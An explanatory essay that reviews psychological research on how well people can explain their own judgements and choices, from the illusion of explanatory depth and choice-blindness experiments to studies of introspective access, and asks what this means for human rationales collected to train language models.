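# Whether people can usefully explain decisions they find easier to make than to explain

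## Why giving an answer does not require being able to explain it

Most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain in any detail why it does. If asked, they will mention the battery and some connection between the ignition and the engine, but they usually can't answer the next "why?" This doesn't make their prediction less accurate. Many other kinds of judgement are also easier to make than to explain. People can tell a fair summary from a misleading one, or choose between two flats and stick to the choice, and then give a thin or mistaken account of how they decided. Psychologists have studied this gap for about half a century. Machine learning researchers took it up later, after they began asking the people who label their data to explain the labels too, hoping that models could learn from the explanations.

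A prediction here means the answer, label or choice a person gives, whether or not they can say why they gave it. A rationale is anything the person offers in support of a prediction, such as a few marked words, a sentence or a list of steps.

### From prediction to theory

The car example comes from *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (1998), where the philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil used it to introduce an ordering of four abilities: prediction, understanding, explanation and theory. Prediction requires only knowing a regularity. People can know that a red sky at night means good weather is likely, or that a computer tends to crash when it prints from a certain program, without knowing why. Understanding adds some sense of how and why things happen, though this sense may stay implicit. People who can tie their shoes may be unable to tell anyone else how to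 do it, and world-class athletes who turn to coaching often cannot explain to novices the moves they execute best. Explanation means putting that implicit sense into words, for another person or for oneself. A theory is more systematic than an explanation and covers a wider range of phenomena in one coherent account.

This is an ordering because the abilities carry over in only one direction. Someone who can explain in detail why the car starts can also predict what will happen if part of the engine fails or the temperature drops sharply, and can probably make a decent guess about a lawnmower. Merely expecting the car to start gives a person none of these abilities. Similarly, a person with a theory can explain, but a person can offer some explanation without having a theory.

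However, explaining an outcome after the fact is sometimes much easier than predicting it. Wilson and Keil imagined the crew of a swordfishing boat who cannot predict the price of their catch, yet can easily explain why it is low once they hear that another large boat has just landed a huge cargo. A person who has to justify a label is in a similar position, because they already know the label. They may quickly find an explanation that fits it, but the fit is weak evidence that they used anything like that explanation to reach the label.

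Wilson and Keil argued that people give shallow explanations because they lack the knowledge to give deeper ones. They considered and rejected two other reasons: that conversation rewards brevity, and that a full causal story might be too hard to remember. Explanations stay shallow, they argued, even when people are only explaining something to themselves, and people have for millennia memorised long narratives with causal structures far more complicated than a car's. This argument rests on everyday observation, so it leaves open how large the gap in knowledge is and whether people notice it.

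### The illusion of explanatory depth

Keil and Leonid Rozenblit published experiments on this in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. For four of the items, they wrote step-by-step explanations that had to connect the steps in a causal chain. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

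The ratings fell. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and a later calculation from two of the original studies put its size at about half a standard deviation, conventionally a moderate effect. The written explanations were poor as well. Wilson and Keil had already described early work in Keil's laboratory in which many students claimed to understand toilets, contact lenses or bicycle gears completely, but a large share of them left out critical parts of the mechanism when they tried to explain it.

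General boastfulness does not explain this, because adults judge their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta much more accurately. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found a similar split in second and fourth graders, who overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. People seem to judge fairly well whether they can list the steps of a recipe, but less well whether they can say why something works.

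One reason may be that people can take "how does it work?" as a question about either a thing's mechanism or its function, meaning what it does and how to operate it. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, suspected that people asked about mechanism consult their knowledge of function. They asked 329 undergraduates to rate their understanding of 41 devices on a seven-point scale. Half saw a photograph of each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed parts, and ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except the spray bottle. The students presumably knew as much about the devices in either case, so the picture had changed which question they thought they were answering. The same thing can happen when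 people are asked to explain a decision.

However, at most part of the fall in ratings comes from people discovering gaps in their knowledge of the device they tried to explain. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people explained one device and then re-rated their understanding of several. Those who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about helicopters, and in a further experiment, explaining a device lowered ratings for how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. People who only copied out a description of a room lowered their ratings too, by about half as much as the explainers did. Part of the classic drop therefore comes from rating oneself twice, and part looks like a general loss of confidence. The finding that people can use a device with ease and explain it badly does not depend on the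 ratings.

### What a label leaves out

All of this concerns explaining how the world works. Explaining one's own decision is harder in one respect, because part of what must be explained is inside the person's head. Chenhao Tan's *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2022) considers both difficulties together in the context of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.

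To train a model on labelled examples, a program gives it one input at a time, compares the model's guess with the label that people gave, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Over many examples, the guesses come to match the labels. Nobody has to know why any label is right for this to work. A rationale can be added to the training data for the model to learn from or reproduce alongside the label. It can also be used after training to judge the explanations that the model produces.

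Both uses depend on the people who supplied the label also having supplied a valid reason for it. Tan argued that this cannot be taken for granted. Labelling is prediction in Wilson and Keil's sense, and people can predict without being able to explain. Most people know not to slap a stranger, but few could derive this from a theory of morality. A request for reasons is also often a request to report a mental process, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that such reports can be highly inaccurate. Tan added that people will also write explanations for labels that are wrong, so the existence of a rationale is no sign of its quality.

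Even experts can get an answer right and explain it wrongly. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, recalled that in the 1690s Isaac Newton had to judge which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but then gave a faulty verbal explanation that would have led to wrong answers on slight variants of the problem.

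### Three kinds of rationale

Tan sorted the rationales that researchers collect into three kinds, according to the information they contain. One kind, the proximal mechanism, is a partial account of how the input leads to the label. Suppose the task is to decide whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The text introduces the album in one sentence, and the next sentence says that "it" appeared on July 1, 1997. The proximal mechanism is that "it" refers to the album and the date is its release date, so the claim follows. Of the three kinds, this is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation.

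Another annotator might just point to the two sentences. Tan calls this evidence, though it is more commonly called a highlight, because the person marks the words or sentences of the input that support the label. A highlight does not show how those words lead to the label. Tan concludes that evidence alone is not an explanation, but says it may still serve as extra training material.

A procedure gives explicit steps or rules that someone else could follow. In Tan's example, a labeller decides whether a sentence presents two people as married. The sentence mentions "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", and the rationale is that the words "and his wife" stand between the two names. A programmer can quickly turn that rationale into a working rule, but nobody could easily do the same with the remark about what "it" refers to. Psychologists tend not to count procedures as explanations, because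 a person can follow the steps for using a cash machine without understanding how the machine works.

The three kinds answer different questions, and someone who asks only "why this label?" hasn't specified which kind they want. Tan pointed out that "to train a classifier" would be a correct answer. Researchers therefore ask narrower questions instead, and the wording of those questions affects the answers they get.

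How far people's explanations can be trusted also depends on where the correct labels come from. Tan distinguishes between emulation and discovery tasks, following his earlier work with Vivian Lai and Han Liu. In an emulation task, human judgement sets the correct label, as when a crowd of annotators decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the model is meant to reproduce that judgement. In a discovery task, the label is a fact about the world, such as how popular a message became or whether a medical treatment worked. People may be poor at discovery tasks, and a model may pick up patterns they have never noticed. There is little reason to trust a rationale for predicting an outcome if the person giving it cannot predict that outcome. In an emulation task, people can at least supply the correct labels, so only their reasons are in doubt.

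### What "useful" can mean

Whether such rationales are useful depends on what they are for. They may be meant to explain the decision faithfully, by naming what actually produced it. They may be meant to justify the answer with reasons that support it, whatever led the person to give it. Or they may be meant to help a learner, whether a person or a model, do the task better.

Tan mentions research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences that rested on race. For example, an officer might prefer an applicant because of race but cite the applicant's grades, which are in fact better. The explanation justifies the choice, since better grades are a fair ground for admission, but it doesn't give the officer's real reason. Whether it helps a learner depends on the task. A trainee who follows it may become good at picking strong students but will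 be bad at predicting whom this officer admits next.

Each demand also needs its own test. To test faithfulness, an experimenter has to know or control what caused the decision, for instance by changing one feature of the options and seeing whether the choice changes. Testing soundness means checking the stated reasons against logic and the facts. Testing whether a rationale helps means giving it to some learners but not others and comparing how they do on new cases. Newton's account of the dice would fail this last test on the neighbouring problems, however persuasive it sounded.

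Persuasiveness is a fourth property, and it doesn't guarantee any of the other three. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility is easy to measure because one only has to ask readers what they think, so it is tempting to measure it instead of the properties that are harder to check.

### Incomplete explanations

No human explanation is ever complete, so a stricter critic might say that none passes any of these tests. People do not start from axioms and write out every deductive step. The account of the album's release date omits the rules of logic and the fact that 1997 is a year. There is also no obvious place to stop. Shiffrin and colleagues observed that saying water consists of hydrogen and oxygen only raises questions about what atoms are and why water freezes. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) called lay understanding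 remarkably coarse and full of gaps, but added that professional scientists may not be so different and that science somehow works anyway.

A partial explanation can be useful partly because it only has to supply what the listener lacks. Telling a new driver that the key lets the battery power a motor, which turns the engine over, leaves out nearly everything, but the driver still learns where to look when the car won't start. A cyclist who could not draw a bicycle correctly can still spot a loose chain. People also know roughly who has the knowledge they lack. Wilson and Keil described experiments in which preschool children heard that one man knew all about why magnets stick together and another knew all about why a china lamp breaks when it falls. The children were then asked which man would know more about why television screens go fuzzy in thunderstorms. They tended to group electricity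 with magnetism, though they almost certainly knew nothing of the mechanism behind either, so they could pick the right expert with only a rough idea of the kind of cause involved.

Gaps in a rationale do harm only when the recipient cannot fill them, and a model may not be able to fill the gaps that a person can. Anyone who knows what marriage is will see that the rule about "and his wife" should also cover "and her husband", but a program that has only the rule will miss every sentence that uses the second phrase.

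## Shoppers and swapped photographs: reasons that do not match the cause

The best-known evidence that people give the wrong reasons for their choices comes from a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In a supposed consumer survey, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or the interviewer were mad.

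Nisbett and Wilson noticed the preference for items on the right by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. It also appeared among 378 people who judged four nightgowns that, unlike the stockings, differed from one another. Many later writers have taken the stocking study to show that people do not explain their choices by looking inward and reporting what they find. Whether the study supports this depends on exactly what the shoppers got wrong, which is still in dispute.

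### What the word pairs show

In another of their studies, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to steer a later answer. A student who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the target answer, from 10% to 20%. The students then explained each answer. Nearly all could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but hardly anyone offered a pair as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

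When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. To check, they calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had influenced. Nobody can observe the second number directly, so they estimated it by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target answer from the number of cued students who did.

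Suppose that 100 students learn "ocean–moon" and another 100 do not, and that 20 of the cued students and 10 of the others say "Tide". The cue has made the difference for about 10 students. If 4 students say that it influenced them, the ratio is 4 divided by 10, or 40%. If a weaker cue raises the target answer only from 10 students to 15, it has made the difference for about 5, and if 12 students report an influence, the ratio is 240%. The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported the cue's influence, and for others many more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected.

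The ratio compares totals, so it cannot show whether the students who reported an influence were the ones who were influenced. Even if the ratio were 100%, the 10 students who reported an influence might all be people who would have said "Tide" anyway. The uncued group suggests that about 10 of the 20 cued students who say "Tide" would have said it without seeing the word "ocean". If one of those 10 says that he thought of Tide because his mother uses it, he may be right. Nobody can tell which 10 they are, so nobody can show that any particular student's reason was false. The study shows only that about half of the explanations left out something that had made a difference.

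Even the students in that half may have been partly right. A cue might bring "Tide" to mind only for someone who already knows the brand from home. The cue and the mother's habits are then both causes, and the student has named one of them. Nisbett and Wilson granted that the stimuli they studied may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, so people may often have been correct that something else mattered more.

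Some of their other results are harder to excuse this way, because people reported influences that were absent. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a documentary. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

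People could also get the direction of an influence backwards. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. His friendliness or coldness had evidently affected how they judged these features. But the students who disliked him denied this and said that the features had made them like him less.

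### Reasons that anyone might give

When Nisbett and Wilson described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part, and asked how the details would affect someone, the predictions closely resembled the participants' own mistaken reports. They concluded that both groups were drawing on largely shared beliefs about what causes what. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may not have examined their enjoyment at all. They may have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, and checked only that nobody they strongly disliked had been there. Similarly, shoppers may have cited a stocking's knit rather than its place in the row because knit is a more plausible reason for preferring it.

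On this theory, people will report the real cause correctly whenever it is also plausible. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a fictional applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her intelligence, her flexibility, how sympathetic she would be and how much they liked her. They then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Because only some readers had seen each detail, the experimenters could calculate its true effect.

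For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, which is no better than guessing. The experimenters also questioned women who had never seen the file, only a one-line summary of each detail. These outsiders did as well as the readers on intelligence, with a correlation of .98, and as badly on the other three judgements. Most people have a fair idea of what should make someone seem intelligent, but few would guess that merely expecting to meet a person can make them seem more likeable, an effect psychologists had already found.

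Nisbett and Wilson drew from this a strict standard for showing privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own mental process that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks. A report must be not only correct but also more accurate than the observer's guess. A stockbroker who correctly says how much weight she gives to a company's earnings would not meet the standard on that basis alone, because she may be reciting what she learned in training.

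A reason can also appeal to people because it is respectable. Michael Norton and colleagues (2006) did the research on admissions decisions that Tan mentioned, in which people defended preferences based on race by citing legitimate information about the applicants. Shared beliefs about causes can explain part of this, since everyone expects grades to matter in admissions. But an officer who would be ashamed to mention race has a motive to mention grades even if he knows that race influenced him. His explanation will sound the same whether he is deceiving himself or only the committee. Nisbett and Wilson tried to avoid this motive in their studies by choosing topics, such as stockings and detergents, on which people had little pride to protect.

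### Position or quality

They acknowledged that their tasks were not a fair sample of everyday decisions, because they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own forecasts of which details would matter turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They also allowed that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that readers of Updike might have said the crib affected them because the question seemed to invite that answer. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) went further and concluded that their data as a whole did not hold up under an analysis of such pressures, which psychologists call demand characteristics.

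Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that the interviewers in the stocking study had asked about the wrong cause. Shoppers mostly examined the pairs one at a time from left to right. Suppose each shopper preferred the pair in front of her whenever it was no worse than the last one. Because no pair was worse than the one before it, she would end up choosing the right-most pair, even though she had compared only quality and paid no attention to position. If she then said that she chose on quality and denied that position played a part, she would be describing her decision correctly.

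Newell and Shanks compared the shopper to someone who views a flat on each of four days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. She decided by comparing the flats, and the day affected the order in which she saw them, so it would be odd to say that the day had unconsciously influenced her. Newell and Shanks credited Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller with first making the argument about the stockings, in 1978. On this view, the position of the stockings is a distal cause, one further back in the chain, and the comparison of quality is the proximal cause, which triggers the choice. To show an unconscious influence, the interviewers would have had to ask the shoppers whether they had been comparing each pair with the one before, and the shoppers would have had to deny it.

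This is a good objection, but it doesn't fully vindicate the shoppers. The rule would lead someone to take the last pair because it was as good as the others, whereas the shoppers said it was the best. If they praised its knit or sheerness, they were describing an advantage it did not have. They may have been right about the kind of consideration they used but wrong about the result of the comparison. Nobody recorded the comparisons as they happened, so the rule is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. An experiment could test it by having some shoppers start from the right. If order matters, they should favour the left-most pair.

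The task was also a strange test of how well people can explain their choices. The four pairs were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer any of them, but the interviewers still asked for one. A person who can't say why they chose one of four identical items might still know very well why they turned down a job.

Philosophers have objected to the idea of introspection behind the study. *Telling Just What We Know*, published in *Philosophy* in December 2025, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might be aware of comparing the pairs and choosing one, yet not know what made the last pair seem good. On this argument, her introspection has not failed, because it could never have observed the cause. The article also distinguishes introspection from reasoning about a decision and from looking back on it, whereas sceptics tend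 to treat all three as introspection.

This is limited comfort to anyone who collects explanations, because they usually want to know what made the difference to the answer, and they nearly always ask after the person has given it. If introspection in the strict sense cannot supply causes, the explanations they receive must come from memory and inference, which Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson limited their conclusion to questions that people answer seconds or minutes after a decision, and left open whether someone trained to watch the process as it happened could do better.

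Their claim about observers has held up less well. Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers could, and comparisons with statistical models fitted to people's choices have since provided more precise evidence of this. Newell and Shanks also argued that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions at all. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that this understates the evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes use information they can't report.

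By then the original line of research had nearly stopped. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, counted 2,633 citations of the 1977 article but found no continuing programme of experiments that built on it. Comparing participants with observers had proved too complicated, because many things besides introspection can make one group more accurate than the other. Researchers also had no agreed example of a genuine report to compare with a mistaken one. Johansson and Hall, at Lund University in Sweden, had found a way to produce reports that could not be genuine, at least if people took the questions at face value.

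### Swapping the photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to swap the photographs people had chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of those trials he had hidden a second card behind each photograph, so that the participant received the face they had just rejected while his sleeve covered the one they had chosen.

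Participants objected at the time to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they liked. The rate was higher with unlimited time, but it did not exceed 27% even when the two faces also looked little alike. Participants mentioned other swaps in an interview afterwards, which brought the total to no more than 26% across the whole experiment. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

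People who did not object to a swap explained why they preferred the face in front of them. In reports that Johansson and colleagues published in 2006, one person said that a swapped face looked kind and was like a good friend, and another praised its soft cheeks and "generous nose". People gave much the same kinds of reasons for faces they really had chosen, such as how evenly sized the irises were. In the 2005 experiment, three raters scored the reports for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those reports. The 2006 study compared 163 reports on swapped faces with 228 on unswapped ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of how similar texts are in meaning, and again found very few differences.

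Psychologists call a false account of this sort confabulation if the speaker believes it. Some of the reports could not have been about the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman and was given a photograph of a dark-haired one might say they had chosen her for her dark hair. Other reports could only be about the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she was smiling. Many more could have applied to either face, since a person who likes big eyes may have liked them in both photographs.

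People's explanations of their real choices were similar to their explanations of the swapped photographs, so tone and detail are poor guides to whether an explanation is true. A listener who heard only the explanations would have had very little to help them identify the ones for choices nobody had made. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the normal case, so that we need an argument for treating a report as truthful. The similarity doesn't establish this. Someone who really chose a face for its eyes and someone who is making up a reason on the spot have the same face to look at and the same ordinary words to describe it, so their answers can be alike even though only one is true.

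### Noticing without saying so

All of this assumes that people who didn't mention the swap hadn't noticed it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment had confirmed that the effect was real and that people weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on. Other experiments give more reason to doubt that assumption.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their explanations. The participants mentioned 17% of the swaps during the task, close to the Swedish figure, and 12 of the 32 mentioned at least one. When the experimenters later invited comments and asked about any problems with the task, another 12 described the swaps, bringing the total to three quarters of the participants. Of the 12 who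 had mentioned a swap during the task, 7 left at least one later swap unmentioned. They may have missed it, but they already knew the computer could show the wrong face, and some may not have bothered to complain again.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to measure what people notice separately from what they report. Their first experiment used colour photographs in place of faces. Forty-one people looked at 30 pairs and chose from each the picture they thought others had rated more beautiful. On eight trials, the computer then showed them the picture they had turned down. It stayed on the screen for five seconds while a camera recorded the size of their pupils, which tend to widen when a person is surprised. They then explained their choice aloud. At the end, the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to mark, on a sheet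 showing all 30 pairs, the ones they thought the computer had switched.

The participants had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but they identified 84% on the sheet. Guessing cannot explain the difference, because nine in ten of their marks were correct. They picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had shown no sign of noticing. The ten people who had never objected identified between six and seven of their eight swaps on average, as many as everyone else.

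People's pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at ordinary ones, even on swaps they had not mentioned. Pupil size did not predict whether a person would report a swap. This is weaker evidence than the sheet that people noticed the swaps, since pupils also respond to mental effort. Johansson and Hall's group had recorded the same widening on unreported swaps in 2023 and attributed it to effort in people who were unaware that anything had changed. Pupil size alone can't show which reading is correct, but the sheet supports Grassi and colleagues' reading, because people could say which pictures the computer had switched.

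The result is less clear for faces, which the original experiment used. In the second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white photographs of women with neutral expressions. The participants objected to 60% of the swaps, about as many as before, but afterwards they could identify only 43%. They picked out 20 of the 68 swaps that had passed without comment. Many people may therefore really have failed to notice the swap.

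However, the sheet was unreliable for faces. People failed to mark nearly half of the swaps they had objected to aloud, which they must have noticed. They also wrongly marked about 9% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped. A rough calculation that allows for both errors suggests that participants had noticed about half of the swaps they had not objected to. It assumes that people remember a swap equally well whether or not they objected to it. If objecting helps them to remember, they noticed more than half.

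Some people seem to stay silent because they do not notice the swap. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, had 119 people identify the culprits in filmed crimes, and later asked them to justify identifications they had not made. A warning beforehand that procedural errors can occur ought to make it easier to complain. People who received one spoke up sooner, but they did not detect more of the swaps than people who received no warning. They may have forgotten the face they picked. In earlier work on line-ups, which fits this explanation, between 71% and 82% of people missed the change when one face replaced another. Only 12% to 18% missed it when they had said that the culprit was absent and the experimenter then presented a face they had supposedly picked. People seem to remember what sort of answer they gave better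 than the details of an unfamiliar face.

The card trick may also be more convincing in person than on a computer. Someone handed a swapped photograph across a table has to doubt either their own memory or the honesty of the man who passed it to them. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over fully to in-person swaps. They also used more swaps than the original experiment, and objections became more common as the number of swaps grew. At the first swap, only 10 of the 41 people in the picture experiment said anything, although 31 later identified the swap.

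### Explaining a choice one did not make

Some participants objected to only some of the swaps. When asked about their silence on the others, most of those who answered said they had thought that they pressed the wrong key or that the experiment had gone wrong. Of the ten who never objected, nine had thought the mismatches were part of the experiment, and eight said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. One person reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for the picture on the screen without mentioning the swap.

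These are people's own accounts of why they behaved as they did, so they are open to the doubts that Nisbett and Wilson raised. "I thought it was part of the experiment" is a plausible reason that anyone might offer. But the participants were accurate on points that the experimenters could check. They estimated seven swaps when there had been eight, and they misjudged how many times they had objected by an average of only a quarter of a swap. Ten people is a small group, but their recall of the pictures supports the main point that most of them explained why they had chosen a picture they knew they had not chosen.

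This makes the participants look less deluded than the name "choice blindness" suggests, but it doesn't make their explanations any more faithful. Asking people for their reasons implies that they made the choice, and many will go along with that even when they know it is false. A labeller who has pressed the wrong key may do the same when a form asks why she gave that label. She may notice the slip, suppose that the form is meant to work that way, and write a sensible defence of an answer she never intended. Asking her first whether the label on the screen is the one she meant would catch some of these cases. In Singapore, twice as many people mentioned the swaps once someone asked them whether anything had gone wrong.

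## Choosing homes, films and lotteries: reasons that do match the choices

Most decisions are less strange than those in the stocking study, where people had to justify a preference among identical goods, or the photograph experiments, where they often had to justify a choice they had not made. Someone choosing between two flats, for example, normally looks at differences in rent, size and noise and responds to them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can report how they make choices of this kind. On average, participants were accurate about which features had mattered, but less accurate about how they had combined those features.

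### Working backwards from the choices

Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that described both on nine attributes. In two studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue quality, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, which gave them time to read the table. The researchers asked them to notice how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to report it.

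To check the reports, the researchers first had to find out from the choices alone what had mattered to each person. The usual model gives every attribute a weight, which represents how much the person cares about it. An option's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that attribute. Suppose a renter cares about only three attributes, and gives size a weight of 0.8, quiet 0.4 and the kitchen 0.2. She has to choose between homes A and B, and then between C and D:

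| Home | Size | Quiet | Kitchen | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.02 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

A woman choosing between homes prefers home B to home A because B is so much larger, although A is quieter and has a better kitchen. She prefers home C to home D because D is only slightly larger and is much worse in other respects.

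Nobody is perfectly consistent, so the model gives each choice a probability. The chance that she chooses B over A is 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_B − V_A))), where V is a home's value to her and β is higher for more consistent people. If her β is 10, she will choose B over A about 65% of the time, because their values are close, and C over D about 96% of the time.

Researchers see only the choices, so they have to work backwards to the weights that make a person's choices most probable. Two choices are far too few for this, because someone who cared equally about size and quiet, and not at all about the kitchen, would also prefer B and C. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices to measure one person's weights and method accurately.

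People also take short cuts, and the researchers allowed for three. One is to judge by a single attribute. A renter who looked only at size would choose B and D. Another is to give the same weight to every attribute that matters at all. The third is to ignore how large a difference is and note only which home is better on each attribute. If the renter in the example did this, she would credit D with 0.8 for being larger and C with 0.6 for being quieter and having a better kitchen, so she would choose D, even though it is barely larger. Some of these short cuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods, including the full weighing of every attribute.

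Morris and colleagues fitted all six methods to each person's choices, penalising the more flexible methods because they can fit almost any choices. They also tested the procedure on simulated people whose methods they knew, and it identified the right short cuts for more than 80% of them. Only 40% of the real participants had weighed the attributes in full.

After making their choices, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the attributes they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. For each shortcut, they read descriptions of a person who used it and a person who did not, and rated which was closer to what they had done.

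The researchers then compared each person's reported weights with the fitted ones. If the renter in the example reported weights of 0.9 for size, 0.6 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen, the correlation with her real weights would be 0.94. If she instead claimed that the kitchen had mattered most, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the correlation would be −0.93.

### Better on what mattered than on how

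The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. A correlation can be high even if someone exaggerates every weight, so the researchers also measured how far each reported weight was from the fitted one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap was 0.13 and 0.12 in the two studies of homes and 0.21 for films.

Around half of the people who chose homes, and 15% of those who chose films, had used only one attribute. They could score a perfect 1.0 just by naming it, and most did. The accuracy did not depend on these people, since the average correlations without them were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

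People who used several attributes might still have scored well just by knowing which ones they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues left out the attributes that people said they had given almost no weight, the averages were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51. People could therefore also tell which of the attributes they had used mattered more to their choices.

They were less accurate about their method. In the two studies of homes, 35% and 36% of participants correctly reported whether they had used each of the three short cuts, and 47% did so for films. Picking one of the six methods at random would give the right answer about 17% of the time. People clearly knew something about how they had combined the attributes, but more than half got some part of it wrong. A renter may know that size mattered most to her but not whether she considered how much larger one home was than the other.

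Morris and colleagues also described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The experts underestimated how well people know what matters to them, but they were right about how well people know their method of combining those factors, predicting that 36% would report it correctly.

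People's accuracy varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. The researchers tested whether many traits predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability, attention and how well people thought they knew themselves. None reliably did. Asking people how well they know themselves is therefore a poor way to choose whose explanations to collect.

### What the observers could not see

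An accurate report might not come from looking inward. The renter could remember that she kept choosing large homes and infer that size mattered to her, or assume that she is like most people. Nisbett and Wilson therefore counted a report as evidence of privileged access only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess.

Morris and colleagues applied this test by pairing each new participant, or observer, with a chooser from the film study or one of the home studies. The observers saw the same 100 pairs of options, waited the same seven seconds, and then learned which option the chooser had picked. Afterwards, they answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. The researchers paid observers more for more accurate answers, whereas the choosers had received no such bonus.

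The observers still did worse. Their average correlation for the weights was about 0.63 for homes and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the whole method correctly. Watching someone's choices and knowing what people generally want therefore account for much of the choosers' accuracy about homes, but less of their accuracy about films. The rest must come from something only the choosers knew.

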